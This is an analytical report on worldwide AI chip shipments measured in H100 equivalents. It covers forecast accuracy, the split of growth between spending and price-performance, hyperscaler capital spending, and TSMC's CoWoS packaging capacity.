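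The January table has only part of the last quarter of 2025. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the whole quarter: 2.96 million H100e from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei. These numbers also appear to come from Epoch AI's database, but Nvidia's can be checked against spending data. Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $32.0 billion on GB300s and $15.5 billion on GB200s that quarter. At about $43,000 per GB300 and $37,000 per GB200, they bought 745,000 and 419,000 chips, or 2.94 million H100e in total. The last H100s and H200s account for the rest of Nvidia's figure.

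The table below gives the totals in millions of H100e. Its last two rows are rough estimates.

| Period | Shipments | Delivered since the start of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.2 | 6.7 |
| 2025 | 13.7 | 20.5 |
| January–September 2026 | about 19 | about 39 |
| All of 2026 | about 27 | about 47 |

The totals through 2025 agree with Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which puts cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100e. It also estimates that the stock tripled in 2025 and that additions were 2.7 times those of 2024.

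The 2026 estimate starts from Nvidia's revenue. If sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, Nvidia's data-center division took in about $260 billion from January to September. If compute was again 80% to 85% of that, accelerators brought in $208 to $221 billion. Treating every chip as a B300 at $43,000 gives 12 to 13 million H100e. By You's estimate, Google received about 1 million H100e in the second quarter and 2 million in the third. It probably received another million in the first. Amazon, AMD and Huawei together would add 1.7 million at their pace from the end of 2025, but they probably shipped somewhat more.

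The full-year estimate assumes that Nvidia meets its revenue forecast and that the other makers keep up their third-quarter pace. Higher prices would lower the estimate, and Rubin chips would raise it.

Li found that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the global stock grew at that rate in the year to June 2026, it rose from about 12.2 million H100 equivalents to 32 million, which supports the revenue method's estimate of 31 to 32 million for the same date.

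### How far off the total could be

The largest uncertainty is what Nvidia's customers paid for its chips. If every Nvidia estimate were at the low end of its 90% range, the total at the end of 2025 would be about 2 million H100e lower, and if every estimate were at the high end, it would be about 2.4 million higher. The quarterly estimates could well err in the same direction, because many of them use similar price assumptions.

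Epoch AI's corrections to its estimates for individual makers have hardly changed the total. Raising the estimate for Google's TPUs added about 0.8 million H100e, and lowering the one for Amazon's Trainium2 removed about 0.7 million.

Epoch AI doesn't track every chip maker, so the true total could be higher. If the untracked makers account for just under 10% of the world's computing power, the total is close to 23 million.

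The missing years matter less. If Nvidia's shipments had been growing 2.3x a year before 2022, when Epoch AI's estimates begin, all its older chips would add up to only about 0.2 million H100e. Dean's estimate for everything shipped before 2023 was around 2 million. Even if Dean was right, the table would be missing only about 1.7 million, or 8% of the total at the end of 2025.

The table also doesn't subtract retired chips, but even if chips lasted only three years, removing those from 2022 would lower the 2025 total by just 1.4%.

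Many of the chips in the total had shipped but were not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that the installed stock at the end of 2025 was about 16 million H100 equivalents (H100e) if chips take one quarter to come online, and 12 million if they take two. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it took weeks. But Nvidia can book a sale when it delivers chips to a server builder, before the cloud company receives anything, so the time spent at the server builder must be added to CoreWeave's figure.

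### Checks from outside the sales data

*Datacenter AI Accelerators Q3 2025* (2026), from the market research firm TechInsights, estimates sales of AI processors at $58 billion for that quarter and forecasts $220 billion for the year. Epoch AI's spending estimates add up to $51 billion and $196 billion for the same periods. TechInsights' figures seem to include some CPUs, which could account for part of the difference. The agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates could share an error because anyone measuring this market has to rely heavily on Nvidia's reported revenue.

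Surveys of data centers can't check the total stock very precisely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) collected public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that they held 10% to 20% of all AI supercomputer capacity. Scaling up from that sample gives a total twice as large if the assumed coverage is 10% rather than 20%.

The best-documented users also account for only a small part of the total. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of data-center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to 1.7 million H100e. OpenAI's reported spending of $16 billion on cloud computing gives a broadly similar number. xAI's two sites in Memphis held about 550,000 H100e, and Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana held about 500,000. Together these come to about a sixth of the installed stock if chips take one quarter to come online, so they give only a low minimum for its size.

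The customs records tracked by the Federal Reserve (2026) can't be used to confirm how many accelerators there were. They cover the world's monthly imports of AI-related goods from January 2022, when imports were about 24, presumably in billions of dollars. The A100s in Epoch AI's table for that whole quarter cost about $1.8 billion, so most of the imports must have been something other than flagship accelerators. The Federal Reserve's data on AI clusters come from Epoch AI, so they aren't an independent check either.

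A better test uses China's share of the computing power shipped since 2022, which Epoch AI's customs-based estimate puts at about 10%, compared with 72% for the United States. China's chips can also be added up directly:

- Nvidia's models for China provided about 0.4 million H100e through 2025.
- Huawei and Cambricon provided about 0.75 million in 2024 and 2025.
- Smugglers brought in another 0.66 million, according to Epoch AI, with a range of 0.29 to 1.6 million.

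The sum is 1.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.4 to 2.7 million. If that is a tenth of the world's total, the world has about 18 million, with a range of 14 to 27 million. This check is rough, partly because the customs data run into 2026, but it would have revealed a twofold error.

### The scorecard

The table below compares the forecasts with the measured totals, in millions of H100e unless otherwise noted. "About right" means within 15%, because the measured totals could easily be off by that much.

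| Forecast | Quantity | Projected | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press and analysts (2023) | H100s shipped in 2024 | 1.5–2 million chips | 2.7 million chips | Low |
| Epoch AI (2024) | Stock, end of 2025 | 13 (range 5–29) | 20.5 | Low, but within its range |
| Dean (2025) | Shipments in 2024 | 5 | 5.2 | About right |
| Dean (2025) | Stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.7 | High |
| Dean (2025) | Shipments in 2025 | 11 | 13.7 | Low |
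| Dean (2025) | Stock, end of 2025 | 18 | 20.5 | About right |
| Dean (2025) | AI data-center power, 2025 | 15 GW | 21–26 GW | Low |
| Dean (2025) | Shipments in 2026 | 25 | about 27 | About right so far |
| Dean (2025) | Stock, end of 2026 | 40 | about 47 | Slightly low so far |
| Metaculus (2025) | Stock, start of 2028 | 65 | – | Too early, probably low |

Dean's 2024 figures were estimates of the recent past. The 2025 shipment forecast is the most clearly wrong, because the total would still be about 12.4 million H100e even with every Nvidia estimate at its low end.

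Both stock forecasts started too high, so they missed the growth rate by more than the scorecard suggests. Dean expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it tripled. From the measured 6.7 million at the end of 2024, Dean's growth rate would have given only 14 million a year later. Epoch AI's middle estimate for the start of 2024 was 2.5 million, compared with 1.6 million in its later table. From 1.6 million, growth of 2.3x a year would have given about 8 million by the end of 2025, well under half of what was delivered. The later table leaves out some early chips, so the true starting point was probably a little higher than 1.6 million, but not by enough to change this conclusion.

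However, Dean's estimate of the existing stock in March 2025, 10 million H100e, was close to the 9.3 million in the revised sales data.

Dean's shipment forecasts look less accurate in Dean's own unit, total processing performance, which counts a B300 as 3.8 H100e instead of 2.5. Epoch AI's data on spending and performance per dollar, which use the same unit, imply shipments of about 15.7 million H100e in 2025. Without the weak chips that Dean excludes, the total is about 15.5 million, 40% more than Dean forecast. The same conversion gives 23 to 25 million for January to September 2026, roughly what Dean forecast for the whole year.

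Dean's purchase estimates, based on company budgets, were more accurate than the production forecast. They implied total shipments of about 15 million H100e in 2025 if the five largest buyers kept their share. That total was 9% too high in 8-bit H100e and nearly exact in Dean's unit.

Dean was too optimistic about power efficiency, expecting a data center to need 750 watts per H100e in 2025. OpenAI's capacity works out to about 1,100 watts per H100e. The chips delivered by the end of 2025 have a combined rated power of about 13 gigawatts and would need roughly 26 gigawatts of data-center capacity, or 21 gigawatts without the last quarter's deliveries.

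The fair comparison for Dean's 2025 stock of 18 million H100e is deliveries, because Dean summed production. Comparing it with running chips would reverse the result. The installed stock was 12 to 16 million H100e, so 18 million is too high as an estimate of computing power ready for use.

The forecasts for the end of 2027 and later cannot be tested yet, but they can be compared with recent shipments. If shipments in 2027 matched those of 2026, the stock would grow from 47 million H100e at the end of 2026 to more than both Metaculus' 65 million and the 72 million implied by Epoch AI's middle path. Metaculus' estimate would hold only if shipments fell by about a third. Dean's 100 million would require about 53 million H100e of new chips, twice the 2026 figure. Epoch AI's implied 390 million for the end of 2029 would require the stock to double every year.

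The older forecasts can't be checked against the measured stock. Cotra and the superforecasters projected the size of the largest training run, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a probability. Lohn and Musser did estimate supply in 2021, at 35 million data-center accelerators a year, but the five largest designers shipped only about 20 million in total over the next four years.

### Why published growth rates differ

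Since early 2025, Epoch AI has published growth rates of 2.3x, 3.3x and 2.5x a year. Over four years, these rates would increase a stock of 20.5 million H100e to about 570 million, 2.4 billion and 800 million, respectively. The rates differ mostly because they measure different quantities over different periods.

The next table calculates several growth rates from the same data.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
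|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at year's end | 5.6x | 4.3x | 3.0x |
| Shipments over the whole year | 4.6x | 4.0x | 2.7x |
| Shipments in the fourth quarter | 5.9x | 3.6x | 2.3x |
| Nvidia's shipments over the whole year | 4.1x | 3.0x | 2.7x |

The stock's growth in 2023 is overstated because the missing older chips make the starting stock too small. If another 0.3 million H100e of old chips were included, growth would be about 3.2x.

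The starting date explains most of the gap between 3.3x and 2.5x. Epoch AI got 3.3x in January 2026 by fitting an exponential trend to quarterly sales since 2022, with a 90% range of 2.7x to 4.1x. The same method applied to the updated sales through the end of 2025 gives 3.7x a year. Starting the fit in 2024, with the same unit, makers and final quarter, lowers it to 2.7x. The longer period includes the surge of 2023, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 6x. Extending the data into 2026 lowers the rate since 2024 to 2.5x, the figure in You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

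The January figure of 3.3x was probably too low for the period it covered. Epoch AI's table then had only about a month of Nvidia and Google sales for the last quarter of 2025, so treating that quarter as complete makes sales appear to fall sharply. A fit to the January data gives 3.4x with the partial quarter included, close to the published rate, and 3.9x without it.

The 2.3x figure is the average annual growth of Nvidia's installed stock from 2019 to early 2025. At that rate, the stock grows about 150-fold in six years. The later data suggest that it more than tripled in both 2023 and 2024, which leaves growth of only about 2x a year for the four years before. The average therefore already understated current growth when Epoch AI published it.

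Nvidia's shipments and those of all makers combined both grew 2.7x in 2025. The choice between the two counts matters more in 2024, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start that year, with 1.1 million H100e. Nvidia's and Google's combined shipments grew 3.1x in 2024 and 2.9x in 2025, so much of the apparent slowdown in all-maker growth between those years comes from adding the other three makers to the data.

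The stock grew faster than shipments in 2025 (3.0x compared with 2.7x) because it was still catching up with the earlier surge in shipments. If Li's figure of 2.6x covers the year to June 2026, it suggests that this effect is fading.

Growth appears to have slowed again in 2026. On the rough estimates above, shipments in each of the first three quarters were about twice those of a year earlier, below the 2.5x average since 2024. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown but finds them statistically insignificant and suggests they may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July. Each Rubin counts as 3.5 B300s, so even modest sales would raise the growth rate.

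## How much growth came from spending and how much from cheaper compute

Buyers spent about $39 billion on AI accelerators in 2023 and $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars, according to the quarterly figures behind Epoch AI's price-performance estimates. Shipments rose more than tenfold over the same two years, from 1.3 million to 13.7 million H100e. Spending grew fivefold, and the other factor of 2.1 came from cheaper computing power. In general:

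growth in H100e bought = growth in dollars spent × growth in H100e per dollar

Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and each factor's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. If spending and H100e per dollar both double, shipments quadruple and each factor accounts for half the growth. By this measure, spending accounts for 68% of the growth from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI found earlier that the computing power of the largest AI supercomputers doubled every 9 months and their cost every 13 months, which gives spending a similar share of 9/13, or 69%.

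The split between spending and cheaper compute is an accounting breakdown and doesn't identify causes. Cheaper chips may be one reason buyers spent more, and a rush of spending can raise prices.

### The split year by year

The figures changed substantially within the two years covered by the average. The last column of the table shows the same calculation using total processing performance (TPP), under which a B300 counts as 3.8 H100e instead of 2.5. The 2026 row is a rough estimate and is not adjusted for inflation.

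| Period | H100e bought | Dollars spent | H100e per dollar | Spending's share | Spending's share, by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | 4.0x | 3.1x | 1.3x | 82% | 85% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 2.7x | 1.6x | 1.65x | 49% | 43% |
| Jan.–Sept. 2025 to Jan.–Sept. 2026 | 2.1x | 1.9x | 1.1x | about 90% | about 75% |

In 2024 buyers mostly bought more H100s, the chip they had been buying in 2023. Epoch AI finds that price-performance improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024. Price-performance then roughly doubled in a year as Blackwell chips rose from a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 to almost four-fifths a year later.

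Even the 1.3x for 2024 is too high, because the data for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start that year, and AMD's and Amazon's chips are cheap for their speed. Nvidia and Google alone shipped 3.1 times as many H100e in 2024 as in 2023 for 2.7 times the money, so spending accounts for 87% of their growth.

Spending in the first nine months of 2026 was about $255 billion, up from $136 billion a year earlier. Nvidia accounts for about $215 billion of the 2026 total, Google's TPUs for about $20 billion at the price Google pays, and the other makers for the rest. The 1.1x growth from cheaper compute is the least certain figure, because the shipment estimate assumes that Nvidia's prices stayed at their 2025 level. If prices rose 10%, almost all the growth came from spending. Early sales of Rubin chips would mean that cheaper compute contributed more.

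Spending is measured better than H100e per dollar in every row. An error in the assumed price of an Nvidia chip changes the chip count and the H100e per dollar, but not the spending figure.

### What an H100e costs, chip by chip

The next table divides Epoch AI's price for each chip by the chip's 8-bit rating. The H100 prices are the yearly midpoints from Epoch AI's methodology, because the January 2026 table uses $25,000 for every year. Using that flat price would raise spending's share of the 2024 growth from 82% to 86%.

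| Chip | Price | H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | $12,000 | 0.32 | $38,000 |
| Nvidia H100, 2023 | $30,700 | 1 | $30,700 |
| Nvidia H100, 2024 | $28,200 | 1 | $28,200 |
| Nvidia H100, 2025 | $25,600 | 1 | $25,600 |
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| AMD MI300X | $12,500 | 1.32 | $9,500 |
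| Huawei Ascend 910C | $20,000 | 0.77 | $26,000 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |
| Google TPU v7 | $11,700 | 2.33 | $5,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |

The average across everything sold was about $30,000 per H100e in 2023, $23,000 in 2024 and $14,000 in 2025.

The H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China, accounted for 10% of all spending in 2024 but only 3% of the computing power. Its disappearance from the mix in 2025 was enough to raise H100e per dollar by about 5%, even without improvements in any chip.

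The B300 costs 16% more per H100e than the B200 it replaced, because its price rose while its 8-bit speed stayed the same. Buyers were paying partly for 4-bit arithmetic that runs 1.5 times as fast, which is why Epoch AI rates the GB300 about a third better per dollar than the GB200 when it counts by TPP.

The other is memory. A B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than a B200. At $15 a gigabyte, that adds $1,500 to the cost of making the chip. At a gross margin of 75%, it adds $6,000 to the price, which is the entire price difference between the two chips. A buyer short of memory would see the B300 as the cheaper chip, because it costs about $150 per gigabyte, compared with nearly $200 for the B200 and more than $300 for an H100.

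The choice of unit will matter even more with Rubin. If a Rubin cost $60,000 (an invented price), the cost per H100e would be $6,800 at 8 bits, 60% below the B300's, and $15,000 at 16 bits, only 13% below. Measured at 8 bits, 2027 would look like a year of cheaper compute, but at 16 bits it would look like another year of heavy spending.

### Margins, in-house chips, memory and buildings

A chip's price can fall because it has become cheaper to make or because the seller takes less profit. An H100 cost 17% less in 2025 than in 2023, so a dollar spent on the same chip bought 1.2 times as much computing power without any advance in manufacturing.

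The whole market seems to have followed a similar pattern. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing Epoch AI, puts spending on the components of AI chips at $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, with memory responsible for about two-thirds of the increase. That works out to roughly $4,200 per H100e shipped in 2024 and $3,800 in 2025, a fall of about 10%, while the average price fell by almost 40%. Most of the price drop therefore came from a narrower gap between component cost and price. Spending and shipments don't line up exactly by year, because suppliers make the parts months before the chips ship. Some of the narrowing also reflects the growing share of Google's TPUs, which carry a smaller markup. Still, these figures suggest that the gains of 2025 can't be extrapolated as if they were all technical progress.

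Google's TPUs made up about 7% of spending in 2025 and 21% of the computing power. Without TPUs, the average price per H100e fell from about $25,000 in 2024 to $17,000 in 2025, so computing power per dollar improved 1.5x, compared with 1.65x when TPUs are included.

TPUs look cheap partly because Epoch AI counts what Google pays Broadcom for them, while for Nvidia chips it counts what an outside customer pays. Anthropic is paying about $25,000 per TPU v7, racks included, or about $10,700 per H100e. If all of Google's chips were priced at twice what Google pays, total spending would be about 7% higher in both 2024 and 2025, so the growth rate between those years would hardly change.

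The growth rate could change from 2026 on, as more TPUs go to outside buyers at the prices those buyers pay. TIKR reports that Broadcom's sales of custom accelerators grew more than 3.5-fold in the year to its third fiscal quarter. Google's TPU shipments, measured in H100e, were 1.6 and 2.5 times their year-earlier levels in the two calendar quarters that overlap with that fiscal quarter. Broadcom was probably earning more per H100e than a year earlier, though its sales also include chips for other customers.

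Higher memory prices could undo some of the recent gains by raising spending without adding any H100e. A B300 holds 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, worth about $4,300 at $15 a gigabyte. If the memory price doubled and Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, the chip's price would rise 10%. If Nvidia kept its 75% margin on that cost, the price would rise 40%.

Chip prices also exclude servers, networks and buildings. Dean estimated that Microsoft, which bought Nvidia chips almost exclusively, spent $39,000 on AI servers for each H100e it added in 2024. That is 38% more than the price of an H100 that year, the same premium as for a complete eight-GPU server. Buildings, power and cooling cost extra.

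These extra costs don't necessarily alter the split. The power that a dollar's worth of chips draws has stayed roughly flat, according to Epoch AI, so the cost of housing the chips should have grown about as fast as spending on them. The extra costs do matter when comparing makers. A dollar's worth of TPU v7s draws 2.5 times as much power as a dollar's worth of B300s. Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* puts the all-in cost of a TPU v7 system 44% below that of a comparable GB200 server, a much smaller advantage than the 66% gap in chip price per H100e.

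### Silicon area and performance per area

Dean's forecast for AI 2027 splits the same growth without using prices. It projected that total chip area would grow 1.65x a year and computing power per unit of area 1.35x. On a logarithmic scale, chip area would account for 63% of the growth, and computing power per unit of area for 37%.

Nvidia's shipments allow a rough check of Dean's forecast for 2025. Nvidia shipped about 3.1 million H100-sized dies in 2024 and 7.2 million in 2025, counting one die per Hopper and two per Blackwell and leaving out the H20. Total die area therefore grew 2.3x, far more than forecast. TPP per die grew 1.45x, somewhat more than forecast, and 8-bit speed per die grew only 1.2x. The forecast was low mainly because Nvidia got much more silicon packaged and delivered than Dean expected.

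The two splits can give quite different impressions of one year:

| Nvidia, 2024 to 2025, by TPP | Volume factor | Improvement factor | Volume's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars × TPP per dollar | 1.7x | 1.9x | 45% |
| Chip area × TPP per area | 2.3x | 1.45x | 69% |

The two splits differ because the price of silicon fell. Buyers paid Nvidia about $28,000 per H100-sized die in 2024 and $21,000 in 2025. This 25% fall counts as cheaper computing in the spending split but doesn't appear in the area split. The area split is more useful for judging what factories would have to build, and the spending split is better for judging whether anyone can pay for it.

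Dean's forecasts, which also covered total spending on AI data centers, imply that growth from 2025 to 2026 would come equally from higher spending and cheaper compute. Spending would grow 1.5x, from $400 billion to $600 billion, and production per dollar would also grow 1.5x. Shipments in 2026 are on course to be close to Dean's 25 million H100e, but the growth has come mostly from spending. Chip spending has grown nearly 1.9x, while price-performance has barely changed.

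### Hyperscaler capital spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). By October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). These plans total as much as $740 billion, about 1.8 times the 2025 amount. Futuriom's *Hyperscaler AI Spending Doubts Rising* (2026) gives the same growth rate for the plans as of April, after average growth of 60% in 2025.

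Capex would have been a poor substitute for chip spending before 2025. Epoch AI finds that the cash capex of these four companies and Oracle grew about 70% a year from the spring of 2023 to early 2026. Two years at that rate multiply capex by 2.9, but chip spending grew fivefold from 2023 to 2025. Capex might seem a good substitute more recently, since chip spending grew 1.6x in 2025 and about 1.9x in the first nine months of 2026.

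Much of the difference comes from what the companies buy, since capex also pays for land, buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, and in Amazon's case for warehouses. Dean estimates that AI servers accounted for 55% of Microsoft's 2024 capex, 50% of Meta's, 42% of Google's and 33% of Amazon's, or about 44% overall. Dean expected the overall share to reach 57% in 2025. By these estimates, capex would grow 1.4x, from $226 billion to $320 billion, while spending on AI servers would grow 1.8x. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) attributes about 75% of 2026 capex to AI, but that includes data centers as well as servers. A rising share can't make chip spending outgrow capex indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

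Hyperscalers are also not the only buyers, and Nvidia's sales to other customers have been growing faster. In addition, when a company adds data center capacity through a finance lease, cash capex misses most of it at first, because the company commits to years of payments but spends little cash at the start.

Capex forecasts have erred in the same way as the chip forecasts. The Next Web (2026), citing figures that Reuters compiled, reported that Wall Street's consensus forecast for 2026 AI capex rose about 50% between January and July of that year, from roughly $485 billion to about $730 billion.

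## Advanced packaging capacity at TSMC

Nearly every accelerator those budgets paid for was made using CoWoS, TSMC's process for joining logic dies and memory in one package. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so analysts estimate it, often from what equipment suppliers tell them. Their estimates for the end of 2026 have ranged from 88,000 to 150,000 wafers a month.

### What CoWoS does and what a new line needs

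Each HBM stack in an H100 or a B200 exchanges data with the logic die over 1,024 parallel connections, compared with 32 for an ordinary graphics memory chip. The wiring in a conventional package's organic board is too coarse to fit thousands of connections into a few millimeters. CoWoS adds an interposer, a thin layer that TSMC can wire much more finely because it patterns the layer with chipmaking tools. TSMC places the dies and memory on a wafer of interposers, cuts the wafer up and mounts each piece on an organic substrate. Without the interposer, a designer would have to use slower memory placed farther from the die.

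The first version, CoWoS-S, uses a single slab of silicon as the interposer. Each exposure through a mask prints at most about 858 square millimeters, an area called a reticle. TSMC can join several exposures, but a one-piece interposer is limited to about 3.3 reticles, according to 龙 in *SemiAnalysis：谷歌下一代TPU将采用英特尔EMIB-T封装*. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia uses for Blackwell, exceeds that limit by replacing the slab with small silicon bridges and a layer of wiring around them. Virtually all flagship accelerators use one of these two versions, according to the research firm Futurum.

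The brokerage KGI named land, trained staff, cleanrooms and construction as constraints on adding CoWoS capacity in *Further upside for CoWoS capacity expansion* (2026). Tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). TSMC can save time by repurposing space, and KGI expected the company to give CoWoS part of a plant meant for another packaging process.

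A new line or package design also has to reach a good yield. Epoch AI reports that CoWoS-L yields were low at first, but a mask change fixed the problem by late 2024. By May 2026, TSMC's largest packages in volume production covered 5.5 reticles and had a 98% yield, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*.

Advanced packaging is scarce but cheap relative to the price of an accelerator. Epoch AI puts the price of a CoWoS-L wafer at $17,000, or about $1,100 per B200. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a rise that would add roughly $220 to a chip that sells for $37,000.

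### From wafers to chips

Converting packaging capacity into computing power takes four numbers:

H100e per month = wafers per month × packages per wafer × yield × H100e per package

The second number depends on the size of the interposer. Epoch AI estimates it by laying out the dies and the HBM stacks, each 11 millimeters square, and counting how many such layouts fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. A B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimeters and eight stacks, which need roughly 54 by 57 millimeters, so about 16 fit. With a yield of 95% and the 70,000 wafers a month that TSMC could package at the end of 2025, the result is:

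70,000 × 16 × 0.95 × 2.53 ≈ 2.7 million H100e per month

If TSMC had packaged only B200s, the roughly 600,000 wafers behind the chips shipped in 2025 would have yielded 23 million H100 equivalents, or 38 per wafer. Chipmakers other than Huawei delivered about 13 million, or 22 per wafer. Nvidia's unsold H20s and H200s used roughly 50,000 wafers, and about 13% of capacity went to customers other than the four largest designers. Much of the rest went into Hoppers, TPUs and other chips that deliver less computing power per wafer than a B200.

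Larger packages reduce the number of chips per wafer, but they don't necessarily reduce the computing power per wafer. The next table applies the same geometry to three chips, before yield losses. The Rubin row assumes the largest package size in volume production, 5.5 reticles, so at least nine should fit on a wafer.

| Chip | Packages per wafer | Logic dies per wafer | H100e per wafer, 8-bit | H100e per wafer, 16-bit |
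|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 28 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| B200 | 16 | 32 | 40 | 40 |
| Rubin (largest possible package) | 9 | 18 | 79 | 36 |

A packaging wafer holds 43% fewer B200s than H100s but slightly more logic dies, because each B200 has two dies and eight memory stacks, while each H100 has one die and six stacks. Each B200 die is also a quarter faster than an H100 die. Rubin would roughly double the B200's 8-bit computing power per wafer even at the largest package size, but its 16-bit computing power per wafer could be slightly lower than the B200's.

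Wasted space becomes a serious problem as packages get larger, because packages are rectangular and wafers are round. TSMC plans 14-reticle packages with 20 HBM stacks for 2028. In a straight grid, only two square packages of that size would fit on a wafer, covering about a third of it. TSMC is developing CoPoS, a process that replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 to 2029.

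### The capacity record

Epoch AI takes its year-end figures from the industry site SemiWiki and TrendForce. The 2026 row uses more recent estimates because Epoch AI's range of 90,000 to 110,000 now looks too low.

| End of year | Wafers per month | Growth of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | – |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6x |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9x |
| 2026 (latest estimate) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9x |

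TSMC said in May 2026 that its CoWoS capacity would grow more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or at least about 19-fold in total. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, as Chen reports, it must have been below about 10,600 in 2022. Capacity a year later was estimated at 13,000 to 16,000, so the outside estimates are consistent with TSMC's growth rate.

Early forecasts for 2025 were far too low. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) revisits an August 2023 forecast that the industry's capacity would be 25,000 to 30,000 wafers a month in 2025 and that a bottleneck was unlikely after 2024. By January 2025, TSMC was forecast to pass 80,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. *TSMC's AI Chip Capacity Growth Ahead Of Schedule Says Morgan Stanley* (Wccftech) gives the same number for 2025. These later forecasts were somewhat too high.

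### Successive forecasts for the end of 2026

In October 2024, the Taiwanese news outlet MoneyDJ reported a forecast of 140,000 to 150,000 wafers a month in 2026. TechPowerUp attributed it to supply-chain sources, who said that TSMC had already ordered tools for 2026. The same sources had previously expected 100,000 to 120,000 but raised their forecast because of urgent demand from large AI customers. TechSpot noted that TSMC had gone back to its suppliers to plan for more.

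Eight months later, DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research and news company, forecast only 88,000. It expected US export restrictions to cut sales to China sharply and growth in Nvidia's high-end GPU shipments to slow. It also thought expansion at other packagers made a shortage unlikely. Its forecast implied about 70,000 for the end of 2025, which was right, so the error was entirely in the growth it expected for 2026. In September 2025, JPMorgan forecast 95,000.

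Both forecasts were close to TSMC's announced plan at the time. Growth of 1.6x a year from 37,500 at the end of 2024 gives 96,000 at the end of 2026.

Morgan Stanley then raised its estimate twice, first from 90,000 to 100,000 and then, in November 2025, to between 120,000 and 130,000. For the first increase, it cited demand for AI chips and the 3-nanometer wafers that Rubin would need, according to *TSMC stock target raised at Morgan Stanley on expected earnings beat*. Deep News' *Morgan Stanley Raises TSMC's CoWoS Capacity Forecast* (2025) explains the second by noting that Jensen Huang had visited Taiwan to secure capacity for Rubin, and that TSMC had decided to make another 20,000 3-nanometer wafers a month. Those wafers would need packaging, so CoWoS capacity had to grow too. Morgan Stanley warned that the timing depended on construction and tool installation.

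The estimates changed less in 2026. In March, *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (Zeng, 2026) put TSMC's target at 125,000. In June, TrendForce's news service reported a range of 120,000 to 140,000, citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*. In July, the Taiwanese site TechNews reported that the bank Mizuho had raised its forecast from 120,000 to 140,000 because of demand for server CPUs. The same month, equipment makers said TSMC had originally planned 110,000 but would pass 130,000, according to Eastmoney's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026).

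| Forecast made | Forecaster | Wafers per month, end of 2026 | Midpoint compared with 130,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | MoneyDJ | 140,000–150,000 | +12% |
| June 2025 | DIGITIMES | 88,000 | −32% |
| September 2025 | JPMorgan | 95,000 | −27% |
| November 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 120,000–130,000 | −4% |
| June 2026 | *Economic Daily News* | 120,000–140,000 | 0% |

The oldest forecast was closer than the next two, though this may be luck, since the same report's forecast for 2025 was too high. Most of the revisions followed changes in expected orders. Tools arrive seven to nine months after they are ordered, so TSMC can still raise its year-end capacity by ordering more in the spring, if it has the buildings. A forecast made more than a year ahead is therefore partly a guess about what TSMC will decide to build.

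Forecasts for the end of 2027 have also been rising. KGI raised its forecast from 155,000 to 170,000 in March 2026, and Morgan Stanley expected 160,000 to 170,000 in April, according to Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026). By July, suppliers considered 200,000 a low target, and optimists hoped for 240,000 to 260,000. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) gives 260,000 as TSMC's plan for 2028, so the optimists' date may be too early.

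### Comparison with AI 2027

For AI 2027, Dean forecast growth of 1.65x a year by assuming that packaging capacity would double annually, then dividing by about 1.2 to account for harder manufacturing. Capacity grew about 1.86x a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026. Over those two years, annual doubling would have brought it to 150,000 wafers a month, and growth of 1.65x a year would have brought it to 102,000.

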